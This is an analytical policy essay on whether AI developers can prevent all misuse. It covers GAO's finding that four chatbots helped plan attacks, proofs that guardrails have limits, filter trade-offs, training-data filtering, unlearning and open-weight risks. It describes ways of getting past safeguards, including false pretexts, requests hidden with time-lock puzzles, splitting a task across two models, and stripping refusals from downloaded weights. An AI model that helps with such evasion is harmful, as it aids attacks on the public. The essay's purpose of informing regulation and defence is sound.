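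All four platforms had some safeguards, which included refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them every time and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked what they could through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". The plans contained mistakes. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden the targets.

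GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO also accepted Anthropic's points that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. Results like these could prove a breach of a zero-failure rule but not of a numerical threshold.

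It is harder to judge how much the chatbots contributed. The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI and so could not measure how much AI helped. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its work's scope.

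Anthropic's objection is a good one, because the same investigators might have produced similar plans in 12 hours with a search engine. UK AISI has shown that such a comparison is possible by having non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. Those who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. That is good evidence of uplift in biology, but we can infer little from it about explosives or power stations.

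The tests also expose a weakness in refusal rates as a measure of safety, since an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals if the remaining answers are enough. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises an interview in which Kevin Walsh of GAO described a conversation with one of the companies about more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. He said a third of the responses were harmless, a third were refusals and others steered the user towards something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted from that platform.

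Developers can also act after the model has answered, but in these tests they did so only after the investigators had read the answers. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. Two platforms removed parts of earlier conversations, though GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault.

All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. OpenAI went furthest and reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. Astra refused the prompts behind the three earlier responses that OpenAI conceded had fallen short of its policies. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. The test was also fairly easy, because a real attacker would change a prompt that Astra refused.

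Google also pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it had improved every layer of its system. It also said that the paid US accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones, which suggests that it moderates trusted customers less strictly, although anyone can buy a subscription.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester who lies about the purpose of a request can get harmful content, but it said it could not verify GAO's findings. It asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO had good reason to keep its prompts out of a public report. Confidentially giving each developer the prompts used on its models would carry much less risk, and a developer with a legal duty to fix such failures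 would need them.

Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She has promised an early hearing on AI and is considering a requirement for more rigorous safety tests.

### Why the results differ so much

Anthropic's bounty participants worked for more than 1,700 hours on the newest classifiers without getting full answers to eight questions, whereas GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours on each platform, including Claude. Much of the difference is probably due to the subject of the requests, since Anthropic trained the classifiers in both papers to catch questions about CBRN weapons, and GAO asked about a conventional explosive and the electrical grid.

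UK AISI also found, across developers, that safeguards are often much easier to break outside biological misuse, because a developer may have built its extra filters only for that subject. UK AISI's Xander Davies said in a talk that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes, according to the summary of *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The institute found that even within one subject, models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

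Some of this unevenness comes from differences between subjects. The institute suggests that developers can more easily block misuse when few harmless requests resemble it, which is true of making nerve agents but not of finding software flaws. The classifier results for CBRN weapons are therefore a poor guide to what a government can demand for cyberattacks, the stated concern in the Fable dispute.

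Safeguards also differ between developers. GAO's design could not compare developers, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots on the same 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent. The researchers put hints of violent intent in the prompts, so the study mostly measured whether chatbots detected them, which is much easier than resisting an expert.

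More intelligent models are not automatically safer. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition and found almost no relationship. Differences in scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money developers put into them. If that is right, a government could get large improvements by requiring developers with weaker safeguards to match the best current protection for each subject, without demanding a result no developer has achieved.

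Such a rule would work only while the developer keeps control of the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off the filters around it, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies it no longer controls. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The institute also expects the cost of building a model with any given ability to keep falling, so more developers will be able to build one, and some will protect it badly. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still worthwhile because they delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous abilities, which gives defenders time to prepare.

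## Why blocking all misuse is out of reach

"Nobody can block all misuse" can mean three things. It can mean that no developer has done it so far, as the tests by UK AISI, Anthropic and GAO suggest. It can mean that certain kinds of filter must sometimes fail, as mathematical proofs show. Or it can mean that the harm in a request often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

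Lawmakers should weigh these claims differently. Next year's classifier could end the record of failure, and a proof applies only to systems that match its assumptions. The dependence on outside facts is harder to overcome, because even a filter that interpreted every text perfectly could not determine from the text who had sent it.

### What the proofs assume

Safety training makes bad answers rarer but seldom removes the tendency completely. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how an attacker can exploit the tendency that remains. The paper treats the model's text as a mixture of two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and gives the bad source a small weight α. If the user writes sentences that the bad source would be far more likely to produce than the good one, the bad source's weight rises and more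 of the model's continuation comes from it.

They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Their theorem is that if α is above zero and the two sources stay distinguishable, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any margin ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

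Here β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two sources. Because α is inside a logarithm, extra training adds little protection. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer means the attacker needs 13.8/β more sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama models, so that is at most three more sentences. They also trained a copy of one Llama model to be disagreeable and fed its sentences to the original. The original turned disagreeable after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts.

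The theorem describes a model with no filter around it. The attacker's prompt consists of text typical of bad behaviour, so a separate classifier might well detect it. The theorem also concerns the model's behaviour, and such a prompt cannot give an attacker knowledge that the model lacks. The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is one reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself.

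An outside filter has to judge what a text means. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connects this task to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless every behaviour is permitted or none is. Suppose a program runs a long calculation and encrypts a victim's files only if the calculation ends. To classify the program, a filter would have to know whether the calculation ends, and no general method can determine that.

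Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real systems, but they cite decades of trouble detecting computer viruses as a sign that the practical problem is hard too. The theorem also rules out only filters that give the right answer in every case. A filter that blocks any program it cannot verify would never let ransomware through, but it would block a great deal of legitimate software.

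A filter can enforce some narrower rules exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, if a model could produce any text at all, an exact filter exists if and only if the forbidden set is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always determine whether a text belongs to it. An exact filter can therefore enforce a list of banned phrases, but not a ban on all programs that would damage a computer.

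Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can follow any instruction to put its answer into code, and that the filter sees only the answer and does not know the code. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a harmful one in code, so a filter that must stop every encoded harmful answer has to block everything. The models of 2023 often made mistakes with complicated codes, but Glukhov and colleagues expected better tools to fix this. They accept that the theorem does not cover a filter that reads the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

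Developers want filters to use much less computation than the model, so a filter that processes all of the text may still not have enough time to interpret it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) exploit this difference in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* with a time-lock puzzle, which takes little time to make and a long time to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The squarings have to happen one after another, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*.

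Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. Most cryptographers believe such puzzles exist. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a puzzle's solution as the key, then hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model solves the puzzle, recovers the request and obeys it. A companion theorem shows that filtering the model's answers can also fail, even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that the harm itself is hidden behind a puzzle too hard for any efficient filter to solve.

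Ball and colleagues prove their result for some models, by constructing one that unpacks hidden requests. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that took more than $60 million through a flaw many had thought theoretical. That is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that any commercial model behaves like theirs. Their theorem about prompts also covers only filters without full access to the model's internal workings, so it does not apply to Anthropic's latest system, which uses a probe that reads internal signals.

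NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* describes a proof that a fixed set of guardrails is not universally robust against prompts that adapt to it. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, concludes that developers have to keep finding and repairing weaknesses after release. News coverage has been less careful. The summary of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) says, less usefully, that such systems "can never be completely safe".

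None of these results establishes a minimum failure rate. A model that failed on one request in a billion would be consistent with all of them. They are strong grounds for refusing a guarantee that covers every possible prompt, but they only weakly support the claim that safeguards cannot get much better.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

A vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to make a virus that evades immunity. Wybitul (2025) uses this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* to show why reading the text more closely doesn't help. If both people send the same words and the filter has no other information, it has to treat them alike, so it blocks the same share of researchers' requests as of attackers' requests.

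Wybitul notes that when a model appears to take context into account, most of that context comes from the user. Someone planning misuse can lie and give the same explanation as an honest user. Amazon reportedly bypassed Fable 5 this way, by presenting the task as a repair.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing to show why a model can't block all misuse. A phishing email is an ordinary email about, say, an urgent deadline. The web page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model has no access to that page. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to stop it from writing emails at all. Disinformation works similarly, since an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards.

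They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful no matter who asks for them or why. They originally also listed sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example because a model cannot tell whether the person depicted agreed. Many developers avoid the problem by refusing to generate any nude images, which inconveniences their customers far less than refusing to write any emails would.

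Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, and the concession about child abuse images already supports it. The argument from context is very strong for emails and bug reports but much weaker for a complete nerve agent recipe, which hardly anyone needs for a legitimate purpose.

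### Harmless parts of a harmful task

An attacker can also avoid making a harmful request. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user asks for the components of a malicious program in separate conversations and then puts them together. Each component has ordinary uses, and the filter checks only one at a time.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Any forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who already knew their order would not need the model. Splitting a request therefore helps a competent attacker more than a novice.

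Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested a form of misuse that splits a task between two models. A strong model with good safeguards does the difficult but innocent part of the work, and a weaker model that refuses less does the easy but malicious part. In one experiment, they tried to produce working software with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each. Claude 3 Opus wrote the program and Llama 2 70B added the flaw.

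Claude and Llama together succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, while neither managed more than about 3 per cent alone. Claude failed because it refused, and Llama mostly because it could not write the program. The gain was smaller with another weak model, Mistral 7B, which succeeded in 24 per cent of cases alone and 50 per cent with Claude's help. In a separate test on hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded in about 22 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for the better of its two members.

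These are old models. Jones and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge success and Claude to write the problems, because expert grading of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The percentages are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those figures, and the success rate generally rose when either model in the pair was better.

In these experiments, Claude was asked for secure code and supplied it, as a regulator would want, without anyone jailbreaking it. So even a safeguard that never failed would have made no difference, and the developer of the stronger model could not have seen what happened next on someone else's system.

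### The arithmetic of a very good filter

If a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance rises to 95 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the developer would need a safeguard that fails about once in 5,850 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that the classifier recognises may fail every time, and an attacker who studies each refusal may improve. The developer can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account has about a 10 per cent chance of getting past the same filter, but an attacker with ten accounts again has a 63 per cent chance.

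False positives add up faster than successful attacks because almost all users are harmless. A service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest, it misses one malicious request a day and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones. Wybitul cites a false positive rate of about 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

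| Requests per day | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 |

Only about one blocked request in 500 is malicious, so the developer cannot reasonably treat every block as evidence against the user, let alone report each one to the police. If the filter flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, as Anthropic's newest classifiers for CBRN weapons did, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests, and one blocked request in 50 would be malicious.

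If the developer could catch the last malicious request only by making the filter strict enough to block 5 per cent of harmless ones, it would turn away another 450,000 harmless requests a day to stop one more attack. The 5 per cent is invented, but any filter that gives harmful and harmless requests overlapping scores involves a trade-off like this.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, ten times as many as for 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the total to roughly 47,000. A large developer can easily run that many automated trials, so the number of trials is not the main obstacle.

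The main obstacle is that attackers, unlike the tester, don't pick their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million defeats the filter. A random test of 30,000 phrasings would miss it 97 per cent of the time, and the developer would report a clean result. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online, and the filter will then fail almost every time for readers who copy it.

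### How much usefulness to give up

A model that refuses every request can't be misused in this way, and the theorems cover this case. Ball and colleagues exclude a filter that blocks everything by requiring that innocent prompts get through. Glukhov and colleagues discuss a less extreme version, in which the provider approves every permitted input and output in advance and the model works like a large lookup table. A developer who calls perfect blocking impossible means that it is impossible in a product people would still want to use.

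An official can fairly answer that the product should be less useful. How disruptive this would be depends on the subject. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule requiring users to verify themselves before asking anything about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. An equally crude rule for software would be far more disruptive, since writing and repairing code is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. Refusals can also make people less safe. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* warns that withholding permissible information can stop people from recognising a danger.

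Developers can reduce harm without a filter that gets every request right. *Structured access* (2022) gives the example of a company that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis. The company could remove medical text from the training data, or it could simply vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose patients. Vetting uses information about customers' identity and purpose that a text filter lacks.

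Wybitul proposes a graded system. Anyone could get answers to most questions, but users would have to verify their identity for moderately risky ones and show a professional certificate, such as a biosafety qualification, for the riskiest. He estimates that the identity check costs under $2 per user. The system has almost no downside for requests that the developer would otherwise refuse, because it gives legitimate users a way to get answers. It is less beneficial for requests that are now open to everyone, because the checks would inconvenience honest users.

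An authorisation scheme would still need a classifier to decide which category a question belongs to. Impostors and dishonest insiders would sometimes pass the checks, and researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. The scheme would also create a record of who asked what. In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* called such schemes hypothetical, but by mid-2026 Anthropic was using a coarse one, offering Mythos 5 only to chosen partners.

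Developers can also monitor accounts over time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account is much easier than judging a single request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of messages together and may have evidence from an actual attack. The threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. But Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked. Monitoring is a poor defence against a single irreversible harm, and a developer cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

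Fixing jailbreaks quickly reduces the time attackers have to use them. If attackers find a new jailbreak every 30 days and a developer fixes each one within a day, a working jailbreak exists about 3 per cent of the time. If each fix takes 15 days, one exists half the time. Neither developer meets a zero-failure standard, but attackers have far less time to misuse the faster developer's model.

### Outcome duties that a developer could meet

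For these reasons, no developer can prevent all misuse of a general-purpose model that stays useful, so a duty to do so, taken literally, amounts to a ban. A duty to ensure that no user ever gets past the guardrails is slightly easier to defend, because the developer at least controls the guardrails, but no amount of testing could show compliance.

Zero tolerance makes more sense for material that is harmful whoever asks for it. Legislators can prohibit a model from producing sexual abuse images of children without worrying about dual use. The developer's classifiers will still make mistakes, so the law has to specify what happens after a failure, for example whether the penalty is reduced if the developer quickly fixes the problem and reports it.

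Regulators can still set numerical thresholds if they specify the test. For example, they could require no more than 1 failure in 10,000 on a specified set of requests and no more than 1 refusal in 1,000 harmless requests. A developer can meet that standard and an inspector can check it, but it proves nothing about an attacker who searches for the exceptions. A regulator could address this with a second requirement, such as that a team of experts fails to find a universal jailbreak in a stated number of hours. UK AISI's work shows that the time needed to find one can be measured, and the regulator can raise the required number of hours as safeguards improve.

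Deadlines for repair are outcome duties too. A law could require a developer to block a reported jailbreak and its obvious variations within a set number of days, and leave the method to the developer. Access rules can work the same way, by capping the share of false identities that get past the identity checks in an official test.

A duty to avoid unreasonable risk is also still workable, because a court can weigh the attacks a safeguard stops against the legitimate work it prevents. A limit on uplift is harder to apply. Jones and colleagues argue that developers must keep reassessing a model while it is on the market, because users could combine it with any new release from elsewhere in ways nobody has tested. A model could therefore meet the limit in March and exceed it in June, even if its developer changed nothing.

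## Removing a dangerous capability from the model itself

A regulator that doubts a model's safeguards will work could demand a model that lacks the dangerous capability. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more contagious, nobody can extract the method by jailbreaking the model or by downloading it and removing its safeguards.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked fairly well in experiments on narrow scientific subjects. Making a finished model unlearn that material has mostly hidden the knowledge, which returns after a little more training. Hacking ability is harder to remove by either method because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

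### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that collection contains very little dual-use biology, such as the genetic engineering of viruses. They used this material as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

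Their filter worked in three steps.

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects.
2. Software searched the training data for these terms. It kept the documents with fewer than two of them, about 91 per cent of the total, and flagged the rest.
3. In the strict version, the researchers discarded everything flagged. In a milder version, a classifier reread the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and the researchers kept those it judged harmless.

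The strict version removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent from the last phase. The milder version removed about 5 per cent from the last phase. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions about risky biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard version of this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

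On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored below an unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension in the filtered models.

They next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer had undone earlier protections. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed.

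That is a large improvement but still a low barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more. They expect attackers to be limited mainly by a lack of good training text, since the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons data would be harder to assemble. They did not test how much training text an attacker would need.

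The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Filtered models answered well with the abstract because they could still understand a scientific text, even though they had lost certain facts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

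A search tool can supply the text just as easily. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model probably adds little. This is more reassuring for a model that only repeats what it reads than for one that can combine ten papers and explain them to a novice. O'Brien has warned separately that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve" and is insufficient by itself for downloadable models.

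### How much a filter leaves behind

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering in an Anthropic experiment produced a 33 per cent relative reduction on questions about CBRN weapons. The effect was more modest than that figure suggests. The score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent on a test where guessing earns 25, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and the unfiltered model had known little to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The paper leaves resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

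They also found that a classifier's accuracy poorly predicted how well the filter worked. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. An inspector would therefore have to test the trained model as well as the filter, and a developer whose model failed might have to pay for pretraining again.

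Removing a capability is difficult partly because models can learn from fragments of documents. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

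Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but no worse in subjects further from medicine.

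The ratio improved as models grew, which is encouraging, but it compares each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend, but also that larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. A regulator worried about attackers would care about the absolute level, so a filter that satisfied a rule for one model might not satisfy it for a larger one.

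Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users. Roland and colleagues, whose team included Anthropic researchers, tried to avoid this by confining each sensitive subject to a removable module, a small group of extra neurons inside the model. Training on virology text updates the virology module while the general weights stay partly or wholly frozen. The developer can later delete the module from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. In a model with 800 million parameters and four such modules, deleting one worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The team tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model.

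Developers disclose little about how they filter their training data. OpenAI said it had removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and defers filters for individual harms to future training.

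### Unlearning a finished model

Unlearning would cost far less than pretraining the model again. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other answers the same. One well-known method pushes the model's internal signals towards random values when the model processes text about that subject.

By 2024, researchers had shown that they could often reverse such methods with a small amount of fine-tuning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes, largely from those older tests, that existing methods mostly obscure knowledge without removing it. Newer experiments support that conclusion. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes making a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn a set of facts, then retraining it on 10 or 30 per cent of them. The model substantially recovered the other facts too, which it could not have learned from the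 retraining examples.

In most of the unlearned models, the knowledge also came back after retraining on harmless data. A company that downloaded such a model and adapted it to its own documents might therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned models on unrelated text from Wikipedia, while their models trained on filtered data still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

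*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) shows how quickly retraining can restore a removed capability. On a test where guessing scored about 35 per cent, most unlearning methods brought the model's score below 40. One round of retraining on similar material raised it above 45, and after five rounds it was around 50. With the paper's own method, the score stayed below 40 throughout, but the method's developers ran the test themselves, and an attacker could retrain for more than five rounds.

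A model could therefore pass a test on the day of release and still contain the dangerous knowledge. To check that the knowledge is gone, an inspector would have to switch off the model's refusals and retrain it before questioning it. Even if the model then failed to answer, a different attack might recover the knowledge.

### Pathogen facts and hacking skill

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Someone can be a good biologist without knowing which mutations helped a particular flu virus spread through the air, so a model can lack that fact and retain most of its biology knowledge. They found filtering much less useful against toxic language, which requires no specialised facts.

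Finding software flaws depends more on working out how code handles unexpected input than on knowing isolated facts. Developers could filter hacking manuals and known exploits out of the training data, but a model that had learned from ordinary code and could reason well might still find new flaws.

The best published evidence for this is Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company says it avoided training the model on cyber tasks, yet the model "improved substantially" at them as it became more generally capable. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind at exploiting them.

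Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit as separate abilities, and notes that an attacker needs both. The gap in Opus 5 might mean that a developer can limit a model's ability to write exploits by choosing what to train it on. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which shares a model with Mythos 5, so some of the gap may reflect lower general ability. Avoiding cyber tasks in training is also a much weaker measure than removing all security text from pretraining.

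Anthropic similarly attributed the hacking skill of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, thinks the skill more likely came from targeted training, in which a model practises tasks that software can score automatically. If he is right, a developer could limit the skill by leaving out that practice. Outsiders cannot settle the question without seeing how Anthropic trained the model.

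The removable modules included one for cybersecurity. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting security text, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether the model also became worse at finding flaws. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. According to ITPro, Anthropic also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7, but it still released the model with safeguards that block risky requests.

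Requiring developers to leave specified pathogen knowledge out of a model is therefore a realistic goal, although the experiments so far used small models and proxy topics. If the law required a model to be unable to find software flaws, developers would probably have to make it worse at programming.

### Models that anyone can download

Users can run an open-weight model without the classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring that run on a developer's servers, and they can train away its refusals. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei adds that a developer cannot withdraw weights after release.

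This makes several otherwise sensible outcome duties ineffective. An open-weight model could pass a test of its refusal rate and have its refusals removed the same day. A deadline for fixing jailbreaks achieves little if users can keep the old copy.

A regulator could instead set an outcome that the developer must meet at release. For example, inspectors might remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it with a fixed budget and give it a search tool, then check that it gives novices no more than a stated amount of uplift. The developer could run the same test before the inspectors did. The budget would be somewhat arbitrary, and regulators would have to raise it as computing got cheaper, but *Deep Ignorance* shows that researchers can measure a model's resistance to tampering in this way.

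A much stronger duty would make the first developer responsible for anything a modified copy does. The case for it is that modifying a model costs little and is foreseeable, and the developer chose to publish. Whoever modified the model may be anonymous or abroad, leaving victims with nobody else to pursue. The duty would also give the developer a reason to filter the data before pretraining, when filtering works best.

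However, the developer cannot see or stop what strangers do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risk depends partly on the resources and goals of outsiders. Someone might add weapons knowledge that the original model never had, and the developer would then be responsible for another person's work. If that responsibility were unlimited, developers could protect themselves only by publishing weak models or none.

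That would hurt researchers and smaller companies. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open weights, in a letter that Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the campaign was prompted by the debut of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that approaches American frontier performance. If US regulators could enforce a duty only against American developers, attackers could still use models like Kimi K3.

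Amodei did not sign the letter. He opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. His company sells access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open competitors, but that does not make his point about biology wrong.

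A narrower rule could hold the first developer responsible for dangerous knowledge that it left in the model. If retraining on harmless text brings the knowledge back, the developer had hidden it rather than removed it. But much of the resulting ability comes from the attacker if restoring it takes hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text. This distinction would be workable for facts about pathogens but hard to apply to hacking, where someone might need to add only a little training to a model that already writes code very well.

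## China's numerical pass rates

China already sets numerical limits on what AI models may produce as part of the procedure for launching a service. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to assess the chatbot's safety and submit a report to the regulator. The technical standard for that assessment requires at least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers to be acceptable. Most of the required questions concern political and social content, and the standard doesn't require the developer to phrase any of them as an attacker would.

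### From assessment to launch

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government bodies issued. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface. They exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public.

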